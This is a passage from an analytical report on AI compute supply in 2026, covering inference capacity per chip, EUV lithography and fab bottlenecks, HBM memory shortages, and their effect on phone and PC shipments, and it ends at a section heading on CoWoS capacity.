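An H100-equivalent measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Inference, which means running a trained model, also depends on memory and communication between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips on all three. This index is the basis for Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity.

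Under the simpler measure, the B200 and B300 count as the same number of H100-equivalents, even though the B300 has about 50% more memory and is 1.5 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which many models now use.

The way manufacturers connect the chips matters even more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines how many users a rack can serve with Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model whose trillion weights take up 500 GB at four bits each. Each instance also needs about 3.5 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens. A standard server connects eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory in total. One copy of the weights leaves 140 GB for caches, or 17.5 GB per chip, which is enough for five instances per chip. A rack of 72 B300s has 20.7 TB and also needs only one copy, which leaves 280 GB per chip, enough for 80 instances per chip.

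Memory traffic reduces this advantage somewhat. A B300 can read 8 terabytes per second, so if each instance generates 40 tokens per second, the chip can read 200 GB per token. That is enough to read its share of the weights and the caches of about 55 instances. The B300 therefore runs eleven times as many instances as the H100, although it does 8-bit arithmetic only 2.5 times as fast.

Nvidia reports an even larger gap. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the company's figures as 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference. The result depends heavily on the speed required. In Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents, for instance, a system must meet targets for each agent's output speed and for the wait before its first token. An older chip that can barely reach the required speed has little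 capacity left for a second agent, so it scores very low, even though it could run many agents at a lower speed.

Li expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. This could happen as the gains from replacing old chips run out. Suppose new chips run four times as many agents per H100-equivalent as old ones, and their share of the stock's computing power rises from 25% to 70% in a year. The average number of agents per H100-equivalent then rises from 1.75 to 3.1 times the old chips' level, a 1.8-fold increase that equals the ratio between Li's two growth rates. Replacing all the remaining old chips would add only another 29%, and any further gain would require another generation of chips.

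Memory bandwidth cannot outpace arithmetic indefinitely either. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic 3.4-fold. Extra bandwidth helps only while chips are waiting for data. After that, the slower-growing of the two limits growth, so Epoch AI projected that capacity to run a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year. The October estimate of 2.5-fold growth in sales suggests that even this was too high.

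### From growth rates to numbers of instances

The company in the earlier example ran 4 million instances on a million H100-equivalents. With the same shares and needs per instance, a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents would run 120 million instances. The table shows what happens if hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and the shares stay the same.

| Hardware needed per instance | Instances now (millions) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time |
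|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 120 | 150 | 188 | 234 | 3.1 years |
| Stays the same | 120 | 300 | 750 | 1,875 | 9 months |
| Falls 1.8-fold every year | 120 | 540 | 2,430 | 10,900 | 5.5 months |

The last row is based on the past year's gain in agents per H100-equivalent repeating three times. That is optimistic if the gain came mostly from replacing Hopper with Blackwell. If the hardware needed per instance grew 2.5-fold a year, the population would not grow.

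The hardware each instance needs can easily grow as fast as the total supply, because operators may prefer larger models or longer contexts to more copies. Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the figure falls to 500 million. If each instance generates 35 tokens per second, the chips could run about 570 million instances with the shorter input but only 14 million with the longer one. Hardware growing 2.5-fold a year would take four years to make up for this 40-fold difference.

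For emulations, memory may matter more than H100-equivalents. If all 30 million H100-equivalents were B300s, they would have about 3.4 million terabytes of memory. The Future of Humanity Institute estimates that an emulation that simulates individual spiking neurons needs 8,000 terabytes, so they could hold about 430 emulations. If hardware grew 2.5-fold a year and each emulation still needed the same amount of memory, the number would pass one million after eight and a half years.

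### Sold, running and retired

Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so its totals exceed the working stock, H. If total sales double every nine months and the average chip waits three months for a building or for power, 79% of the chips sold are running. With a six-month wait, the share is 63%. The working stock grows as fast as total sales if the wait stays constant, but more slowly if the wait gets longer.

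Chip sales alone do not show whether waits are getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the biggest sites have kept up, though smaller ones may not have. A data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity, so the 10 gigawatts of chips that Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 would need about 20 gigawatts.

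Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but so far this makes little difference. By January 2026 it had counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents, of which chips from 2022 and 2023 made up only 1.6 million. Even if owners had scrapped all of those, subtracting them would lower the total by only about a tenth. Epoch AI finds that, at recent growth rates, a generation of Nvidia chips makes up less than half of the computing power of all Nvidia chips about four years after its launch.

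Owners may retire chips sooner where electricity is scarce. A B200 does about 2.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an A100, the predecessor of the H100, so a data center that cannot get more power can still increase its computing by replacing working A100s with B200s. The world's computing capacity then grows by less than the capacity of the new chips sold, because old chips are shut down to free up power for them.

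## Chip factories and lithography machines

The processors in AI servers take months to make, in factories that take years to build. ASML cannot make EUV lithography machines for those factories as fast as its customers want them.

### From bare wafer to working chip

A logic chip, the kind that does arithmetic, starts as part of a bare silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. The fab builds transistors into the surface and then stacks wiring on top, one patterned layer at a time. Each layer takes roughly these steps:

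1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer.
2. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it.
3. A lithography tool projects the pattern of a mask, a kind of stencil, onto the photoresist. It exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, moves to the next one, and repeats this dozens of times to cover the wafer.
4. A developer washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the film that this leaves bare.
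5. Other machines clean, flatten and measure the wafer before the next layer.

Names such as "3 nm" and "5 nm" identify generations of this process and don't measure any part of the chip. A smaller number means smaller, more efficient transistors. According to Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 3 nm wafer goes through thousands of steps. It needs about 70 masks, and 20 of them have patterns so fine that the fab uses an EUV tool. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools print the rest. Each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, the width of about a dozen silicon atoms.

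Chipmakers commonly estimate that a wafer takes one to one and a half days per mask, including time spent waiting for a free machine. A wafer with 70 masks therefore spends about ten to fifteen weeks in the fab. Even a fab with idle machines needs about three months to deliver the first wafers of a new order. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month has about 300,000 unfinished wafers inside at any time.

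A dust particle far too small to see can ruin a chip, so fabs make chips in clean rooms. Fans push filtered air through these rooms continuously, and overhead robots carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes.

Some chips fail anyway. The share that work is the *yield*. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a chip, which gives

yield = e^(−A × D)

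where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. A new process starts with many defects, and engineers then spend months or years finding and removing the causes. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of chips the size of a phone processor (about 1 square centimetre) would work, but only 1.4% of chips that fill the largest possible field (8.6 square centimetres). With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the shares are 90% and 42%. AI processors use pieces of silicon close to the maximum size, so they suffer most from an immature process. Designers limit the losses by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones.

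### Years to build a fab

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. SemiWiki quotes him as saying there are "no shortcuts." A new fab therefore reaches full output three to five years after construction starts.

Part of that time goes into installing machines. Patel says ASML assembles and tests each EUV tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, then reassembles and retests it. This takes many months. In October 2026, workers had finished the building for TSMC's second Arizona fab and were installing equipment, and TSMC expected mass production in the third quarter of 2027.

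If a fab takes three years to reach production, increasing wafer output by 25% a year requires almost as much capacity under construction as in operation. The computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and increasing wafer output at that rate would require about fifteen times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Computing power has grown this fast only because each wafer now yields more of it and AI chips take a larger share of the wafers.

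### TSMC's expansion

TSMC was building nearly 20 plants in October 2026. The company plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a Chinese report on its quarterly results. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) quotes Wei as putting the number of projects at nearly 25, but the plants Wei then listed add up to 18 or 19.

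Several of the new fabs will use the 3 nm process. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) lists one in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, as due in the first half of 2027 and one in Japan as due in 2028. In October TSMC announced another in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years later, so TSMC had presumably begun some of the work already. It also expects to double its yearly output of 2 nm chips in 2027.

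Converting existing lines is quicker than building new ones. TSMC is refitting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips and shifting capacity between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm processes. These conversions take capacity away from other chips, so they can help only for a while.

TSMC's capital spending will reach $60–64 billion in 2026, about 50% more than the $40–41 billion that SemiWiki gives for 2025. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 averaged $75 billion, about a fifth more than in 2026. Despite this spending, 3 nm and 2 nm capacity was still short late in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). In October Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded.

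By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment that year as it had forecast at the end of 2025, up from 1.5 times in the first quarter. Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, gave these figures at a trade fair in September, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). TSMC is building nearly 20 fabs at once, four to five times its usual number, and suppliers lack the workers and tools to keep up, so deliveries will probably lag behind the forecasts. AsiaAI.FYI also warns that companies may be ordering too much to protect themselves against shortages. If so, toolmakers that expand to meet those orders could face a glut later.

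Only five companies use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for high-volume production, according to Semiconductor Engineering: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. A sixth, Japan's Rapidus, plans to start in 2027. Tesla and SpaceX have announced a chipmaking project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, on the condition that TSMC operates the plant. All of these companies buy EUV machines from ASML, so a new chipmaker adds little to total output if it only buys machines that another company would have bought.

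### How many EUV tools a gigawatt takes

In March 2026, Patel estimated how many EUV tools it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of data-center capacity. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, a gigawatt needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM, the memory that goes into HBM. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV tool 20 times, so these wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million exposures. One exposure here means one pass over a whole wafer.
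- The other 176,000 wafers need far fewer each, about five on average, which brings the total to some 2 million.
- A tool that processes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 591,000 exposures a year.
- Two million exposures therefore occupy 2,000,000 / 591,000 = 3.4 tools for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools that make chips for one gigawatt of data-center capacity can make chips for another gigawatt the next year. The number of installed tools therefore limits how much new AI hardware can be made each year, but the total amount can keep growing even if nobody installs another tool.

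Patel put the number of installed tools at 250 to 300. He expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700 at the end of the decade. If all of them were used for AI chips, at 3.5 tools per gigawatt, they could supply 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year, about a quarter of that supply. But Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI, and Musk wants another 100 gigawatts a year in space, so those four alone would take 256 gigawatts a year.

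How many digital minds 200 gigawatts could support depends on what each mind needs. If each Rubin module has 288 GB of memory and draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a gigawatt runs about 330,000 modules. If each ran 55 instances of Kimi K2.6, as a B300 can, one gigawatt would support 18 million instances. The same modules have 96,000 terabytes of memory, enough for 12 emulations at the level of spiking neurons. At 200 gigawatts a year, the chip industry could add capacity for 3.7 billion instances or 2,400 emulations annually.

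### How fast the ceiling rises

Going from 250 or 300 tools to 700 in five years is growth of 18% to 23% a year, or a doubling every three and a half to four years. The computing power of AI chips sold doubles every nine months. To sustain that pace while the number of tools grows about 20% a year, the AI computing power produced per tool has to slightly more than double each year. That increase could come from faster tools, a larger share of exposures for AI, or more computing power per exposure.

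AI's share of EUV tools can't rise for long. Patel expects American data centers to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that would occupy 70 tools, roughly a quarter of those installed. The estimate is rough because it leaves out other countries and because many of the chips use older processes with fewer EUV layers. If a quarter is about right, AI's share could at most quadruple, and only if phones and ordinary computers got no advanced chips.

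If the share quadrupled while the number of tools rose 2.5-fold, the new gigawatts per year would rise tenfold, from 20 to 200, which is 1.58-fold a year over five years. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, computing power per gigawatt would also have to rise 1.58-fold a year. It rose about 1.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025, so Patel's ceiling would allow growth close to the current pace until about 2030.

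After that, AI could take no more exposures from other products. If the number of tools grew 20% a year and computing power per gigawatt grew 50% a year, sales of computing power would grow 80% a year, doubling every 14 months instead of every nine.

### Why money raises output slowly

EUV tools are cheap compared with the data centers they make possible. A gigawatt of data-center capacity costs about $50 billion, while 3.5 tools cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% as much. If those tools make chips for a gigawatt each year for ten years, their cost is about 0.25% of the cost of the hardware they support. Doubling the price of EUV tools would therefore add very little to the total costs of AI chip buyers.

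ASML, however, depends on suppliers that are hard to expand. Patel describes four main parts of the tool:

- **Light source.** Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML owns, makes a machine that drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses shape the tin, and the third makes it give off EUV light.
- **Optics.** Glass absorbs EUV light, so the German company Zeiss makes curved mirrors coated with many very thin layers. Semiconductor Engineering reports that each mirror absorbs roughly 40% of the light. After six mirrors, only 0.6^6, or about 5%, is left, so any flaw in the mirrors is costly.
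- **Mask stage.** A plant in Wilton, Connecticut, makes the platform that moves the mask during an exposure.
- **Wafer stage.** European factories make a second platform that moves the wafer in the opposite direction. Both accelerate at up to nine times the force of gravity, and the tool has to control their positions to less than a nanometre.

Patel thinks each tool has about 18 mirrors and similar optical parts. At 65 tools a year, that comes to nearly 1,200 parts, which is too few for mass production, and each part is extremely difficult to make. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. These specialists take a long time to train, so hiring more would raise output only after a delay.

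Suppliers have also been cautious. The chip industry has gone through many booms and busts, and a company that doubles its capacity for demand that never arrives has to pay for the idle plant. According to Patel, each company in the chain plans for somewhat less than its customers ask for, so demand from AI developers shrinks as it passes through Nvidia and TSMC to ASML and then to Zeiss. ASML also has not raised its prices as much as the shortage would allow. The price of an EUV tool is projected to reach $400 million in 2028, up from $150 million, but Patel says the tool's capabilities have grown by even more.

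### ASML's newer plans

ASML has raised its plans since March. In April 2026, it expected to ship at least 60 standard EUV tools that year and at least 80 in 2027. The 2026 figure would be 25% more than in 2025, according to a news report copied on SemiWiki. By July, ASML (2026) had raised the 2026 figure to about 65. It planned 30% more capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. If it does both, it would ship about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

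Demand has risen even faster. By July, ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. In October it announced that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). It was looking into how to raise capacity by more than 30% in 2028, and some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

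The table shows how much this would change the ceiling. The last two rows start from Patel's 250 to 300 installed tools and add ASML's planned shipments. None of the rows account for retired tools.

| Shipments | Tools added, 2026–2030 | Installed at end of 2030 | Growth per year | Gigawatts a year, if all for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 400–450 | 700 | 18–23% | 200 |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then 110 a year | 480 | 730–780 | 21–24% | 210–220 |
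| ASML's plan to 2028, then 30% more each year | 590 | 840–890 | 24–27% | 240–250 |

Even if ASML raised output by 30% every year until 2030, the ceiling would be only about a quarter higher than Patel's. About four times as many tools are already installed as ASML ships in a year, so faster production takes years to raise the total much.

The plans show that orders can get ASML and its suppliers to expand. SemiWiki's figures imply that ASML shipped about 48 standard EUV tools in 2025, so reaching 110 in 2028 would more than double output in three years. Patel was probably too pessimistic about how many tools ASML could make by the end of the decade, though the company still has to deliver the tools it has planned.

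### Faster tools and fewer exposures

The 75 wafers an hour is the least certain number in Patel's calculation. ASML rates its current tool, the NXE:3800E, at 230 an hour. If every installed tool ran at that speed 90% of the time, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 tools, and 700 tools could supply about 630 gigawatts a year.

Real fabs almost certainly fall short of that. Many installed tools are older and slower, and ASML rates its tools at a standard light dose that is lower than many fine patterns need. Light arrives as separate photons, and when few land on a tiny spot, random variation in their number can spoil the pattern. Harry Levinson, a lithography expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, says smaller features will need more photons per square centimetre. A larger dose requires a longer exposure unless the light source becomes stronger.

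Patel's ceiling could therefore be too low by as much as a factor of three. That would greatly increase the amount of hardware the world could make in 2030, but growth of 2.5-fold a year would use up the extra margin in about 14 months.

Future improvements in speed are more modest. ASML expects its next standard tool to process 260 wafers an hour around 2028. A stronger light source, which it demonstrated at 1,000 watts, should raise that to 330 by 2031. An increase from 230 to 330 over five years is about 7.5% a year. If the number of tools also grew 25% a year, total exposures would grow by about a third each year. If computing power per gigawatt also grew 1.5 times each year, total computing power would double about once a year, even if AI's share did not increase.

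ASML can also speed up tools that fabs already have. Many of its upgrades are mainly software, so they require little downtime and raise output at once. ASML expects its upgrade and servicing business to grow more than 30% in 2026. Upgrades can bring an older tool closer to the speed of a new one, but after that the fab has to wait for another improvement.

High-NA, a newer type of EUV tool, can also save exposures. It gathers light over a wider range of angles and prints finer detail. ASML reports that customers have used it to replace three EUV masks with one for some layers, cutting about 100 process steps to 10. Intel was using High-NA tools in production by July 2026. TSMC plans to start only in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough, so High-NA can do little for TSMC's AI chips before then.

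Changes in chip design can also increase the number of EUV exposures needed. ASML says that makers of both memory and logic chips are using EUV for more of their layers. If that continues, the chips for a gigawatt could need more than 2 million exposures, even as each tool gets faster.

### Using older processes

If EUV tools ran short, chipmakers could still use older processes. They can make 7 nm chips with DUV tools alone through multiple patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. This takes more steps, but the industry has many DUV tools. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion tools, its most advanced DUV type, in 2026, twice as many as its standard EUV tools.

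Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel for the podcast, suggested that going back to 7 nm might sacrifice little performance. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third as many as a Blackwell chip. Some of the difference comes from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could also use. Dwarkesh Patel thought old fabs might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

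Dylan Patel replied that comparing operations per second understates the loss. Large models run across many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Larger transistors mean less computing power on each chip, so the model has to be split across more chips and data has to move between them more often. Patel cited tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models at 100 tokens per second, in which Blackwell chips were about 20 times as fast as Hopper chips, although their peak speeds differ only two- or threefold.

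That example is weaker than it looks, because Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same manufacturing process. Most of the gain came from better connections between chips and other design changes, some of which would also work at 7 nm. Patel accepts this and thinks companies might return to 7 nm if computing became valuable enough. These chips would need more electricity for the same work, and any 7 nm fab that switched to AI chips would stop making other products. Going back to older processes could therefore raise the limit on computing once, with little effect on how fast that limit grows afterwards.

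### Lithography in China

China could eventually add a second source of tools. For now, according to Patel, all of its 7 nm and 14 nm production uses DUV tools from ASML, and ASML sells EUV tools only outside China. China still accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, partly because its chipmakers are expanding to serve domestic demand.

Patel is confident that China will make its own DUV tools by 2030 without foreign parts. Patel guesses that it might make about 100 a year, while ASML makes hundreds, but calls this estimate "a shot in the dark". China might also have working EUV tools by then, but Patel does not expect it to make many. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to make it accurate and reliable enough for mass production.

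Chinese EUV tools are unlikely to change the ceiling for 2030 much, but they could matter a great deal by 2035. Patel expects China to expand production quickly over the next five to ten years, with more engineers and more willingness to spend. He sees no reason it could not largely catch up if AI develops slowly enough.

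## Memory chips and advanced packaging

An AI processor needs memory beside it, and that memory comes from other companies' factories. In late 2026 those factories could not meet demand, so phone and PC makers were building fewer devices.

### Why AI processors need HBM

DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of cells but has far more connections to the processor.

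Data enters and leaves a chip along its edges, and the edges are short, because a single chip can measure at most 26 by 33 millimetres. On many AI processors two edges face the memory and the other two connect to other chips. Patel compares what HBM and ordinary memory can deliver over the same 11 to 13 millimetres of edge. One stack of HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, has 2,048 data connections that each carry about 10 billion bits per second:

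2,048 × 10 × 10^9 / 8 = 2.56 × 10^12 bytes per second

That is about 2.5 terabytes per second. DDR5, the ordinary memory in current PCs and servers, fits only 64 or 128 connections into that space and delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, a fortieth to a twentieth as much.

The B300 in the earlier example could serve about 55 instances of Kimi K2.6 at 40 tokens per second, because its eight HBM stacks deliver 8 terabytes per second. DDR5 connected along the same chip edges would deliver 0.5 to 1 terabyte per second, enough for one to five instances at that speed. At 4 tokens per second, the B300 with DDR5 could serve 34 to 71 instances.

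Slow minds could therefore run on ordinary memory. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this for AI agents that work for hours without supervision. Dylan Patel replied that customers don't want slow models. By his estimate, Anthropic could run one of its models at half speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, yet it doesn't offer this. The processor would also sit idle most of the time, which would waste the output of scarce logic fabs. Both objections would matter less to an operator who wanted as many minds as possible and didn't care about their speed.

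### How makers stack the chips

An HBM stack takes several steps beyond ordinary DRAM production:

1. The fab etches thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM die (one chip on the wafer) and fills them with copper. Engineers call these connections through-silicon vias.
2. A grinding machine thins the wafer from behind to a few hundredths of a millimetre.
3. Test equipment picks out the working dies. A bonding machine stacks them, typically 8 or 12 high, on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Tiny solder bumps join the copper in each die to the copper in the next.
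4. Resin fills the gaps, and the maker tests the finished stack.

One bad joint can ruin a whole stack of dies. If each of 12 bonding steps succeeds 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks work (0.99^12). At 97% per step, only 69% work, and each failed stack wastes the good dies in it.

These losses are one reason a gigabyte of HBM uses so much wafer area. The vias and the wide connection to the processor also take space that could hold memory cells. If an HBM die needed twice the area of an ordinary die with the same capacity, and two thirds of the dies ended up in working stacks, each gigabyte would use three times as much wafer area.

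Manufacturers see about the same ratio. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) give a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" and say it rises with each generation of HBM. In May 2026 Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put it at more than three, according to Otto (2026), in *Micron*. Dwarkesh Patel used a range of three to four. To make one more gigabyte of HBM for AI processors, a memory maker therefore has to give up three or four gigabytes of memory for phones, PCs or ordinary servers.

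### Why the makers stopped building fabs

SK Hynix introduced HBM, and Samsung and Micron followed. All three also make standard DRAM, and they have been through many gluts. One maker's DRAM can usually replace another's, so when supply exceeds demand, prices fall for everyone. The makers lost money on memory in 2023, and according to Patel they built no new fabs for three to four years.

Patel says the coming shortage was foreseeable in 2024, when new models that reasoned at length needed longer contexts, which required larger KV caches. Memory prices took about a year to reflect this demand, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building fabs. Since a fab takes two years to build, the first additional wafers arrive more than three years after the first signs of demand. Patel expects no significant new fab space before late 2027 or 2028.

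In December 2025, Micron gave these dates for its new plants:

| Plant | Expected start |
|---|---|
| HBM packaging, Singapore | Significant output in 2027 |
| First Idaho fab | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Second Idaho fab | Operating by the end of 2028 |
| First New York fab | Output in 2030 or later |

Full output will come even later. In June 2026 Micron blamed the slow pace on long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure.

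Makers can add some capacity sooner. Micron bought a fab from a Taiwanese company that made older kinds of chips, and several makers have converted clean rooms from NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state disks, to DRAM. They can also fit more bits on each wafer by moving to a newer process, which is how Micron planned to get most of its growth in 2026. But Micron reports that each new process adds fewer bits than the one before. In December 2025 it expected the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow about 20% in 2026, a rate at which they would double every 3.8 years.

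A larger gain could come from 3D DRAM, which builds memory cells in many layers on one die. Patel thinks it will very likely arrive by the end of the decade or early in the next. It requires a very different mix of machines, so makers will have to refit their fabs before it adds much output.

### Prices and contracts in late 2026

Ordinary DRAM used to cost $3 to $4 per gigabyte, but by March 2026 it cost about $12, according to Patel. Micron's accounts suggest that prices kept rising. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 57% in the quarter to November 2025. In the quarter to August 2026 it was 87%, and revenue was almost five times that of a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). If production costs per gigabyte stayed the same, prices rose about 3.3-fold in those nine months (0.432 / 0.13). Costs probably fell a little, so the true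 increase may be somewhat smaller.

Micron now spends 13 cents to make memory that it sells for a dollar, but the industry's output grows by only about 20% a year.

High prices for ordinary DRAM have also given memory makers less reason to switch to HBM. Naji, in *Total Recall*, describes HBM as selling for three to four times the price of ordinary DRAM, with higher margins. Much of that advantage disappeared once ordinary DRAM had tripled in price. In October 2026, Micron expected sharply higher HBM prices to narrow the gap in profitability, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). This implies that ordinary DRAM was the more profitable product. AI companies now have to outbid phone and PC makers for each wafer.

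Large buyers have responded by signing long contracts. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 agreements that oblige customers to pay for fixed volumes whether or not they take them. Those with carmakers generally run for three years and the others typically for five, to the end of 2030. Together they cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM and a third of its NAND. The largest agreements set a minimum price and a maximum near the mid-2026 market price. The minimum protects Micron if a glut returns, which gives it one less reason to be cautious about building new fabs, but it cannot make those fabs open sooner. By October Micron had also sold most of the HBM it will make in 2027.

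Micron said in June that it could not see when supply would catch up with demand, and by October it expected even tighter supply in 2027 and 2028. The market researcher IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028.

### Fewer phones and PCs

IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). AI's share is probably smaller, since Micron's agreements also include carmakers and consumer electronics companies.

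The table gives IDC's December 2026 forecasts in millions of devices. The 2026 figure for phones comes from 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese report on the same forecast. The 2025 figure for PCs is calculated from IDC's growth rate.

| Shipments (millions) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 | – | 180 |
| PCs | 296 | 255 | 227 |

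In February 2026, IDC expected phone shipments to grow 1.9% in 2027, but it now expects them to fall 12.6%. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year before, a record drop according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In March, Patel made an even more pessimistic forecast of 800 million phones in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, which so far looks too low.

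Sales of cheap phones are falling first. Shipments of phones under $100 fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC, while Apple and Samsung both sold more phones than a year before. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and the manufacturer has little profit to absorb a rise in memory prices. Patel estimates that the cost of the 12 GB of DRAM in an iPhone rose from about $50 to $150, an increase that a buyer spending $1,000 may accept.

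### How much more memory AI can take from consumers

The drop in phone and PC sales frees surprisingly little memory for AI. From 2025 to 2027, yearly shipments fall by about 314 million phones and 69 million PCs. If each phone had 4 GB of DRAM and each PC 16 GB, that would free 2.4 billion GB a year. A gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers would yield 0.8 billion GB of HBM. That is enough for 2.7 million Rubin modules, or about eight gigawatts of data-center capacity.

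AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, and Micron's low-power modules allow more than 50 terabytes of it in a rack. A rack of 72 Rubin modules has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as 62 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. If each rack also had 50 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, the freed wafers would supply enough memory for less than five gigawatts of data centers a year. Patel expected American data centers alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

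If memory makers stopped supplying phones and PCs in 2027, they could free another 11 billion GB, assuming the average remaining phone uses 8 GB. That would equip about 22 gigawatts a year, roughly as much as those American data centers added in 2026. The makers would also have to take memory from the buyers of expensive phones and laptops, who can pay the most to keep it.

IDC's estimate implies a similar limit. If AI uses half of all memory capacity, its share can at most double. Suppose AI's need for memory grows 2.5-fold a year, in step with the computing power of the chips sold, while total memory output grows 20%. AI's share grows by a factor of 2.5 / 1.2 = 2.08 a year and reaches 100% after about eleven months. If AI uses only a quarter today, reaching 100% takes twice as long. After that, AI's memory supply can grow no faster than the industry's total output.

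Chinese suppliers may ease the pressure on consumers. *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments* (Liang, 2026) mentions reports that Apple and Samsung's phone business are considering buying Chinese memory. If they do, the three large makers can move more of their own wafers to AI.

### How processors and memory become one module

Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry thousands of connections from each HBM stack to the processor, because their wires are too coarse. Advanced packaging solves this by placing the chips on a layer with much finer wiring. TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", works roughly like this:

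1. TSMC prints fine wiring on a wafer to make interposers, the layers that will connect the chips. An interposer needs no transistors.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer and solder them down through thousands of tiny bumps.
3. Resin fills the gaps around the chips. A grinder then thins the wafer from behind until the vertical connections through it are exposed.
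4. A saw cuts the wafer into modules. Machines mount each one on a substrate, a small and dense circuit board, and test it.

Some newer interposers use silicon only where the wiring has to be finest and resin elsewhere. Either way, a module with two full-size processor dies and eight HBM stacks covers about 2,700 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds only a dozen or so. A fault during packaging can waste all the working dies and memory stacks in a module.

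### CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2028

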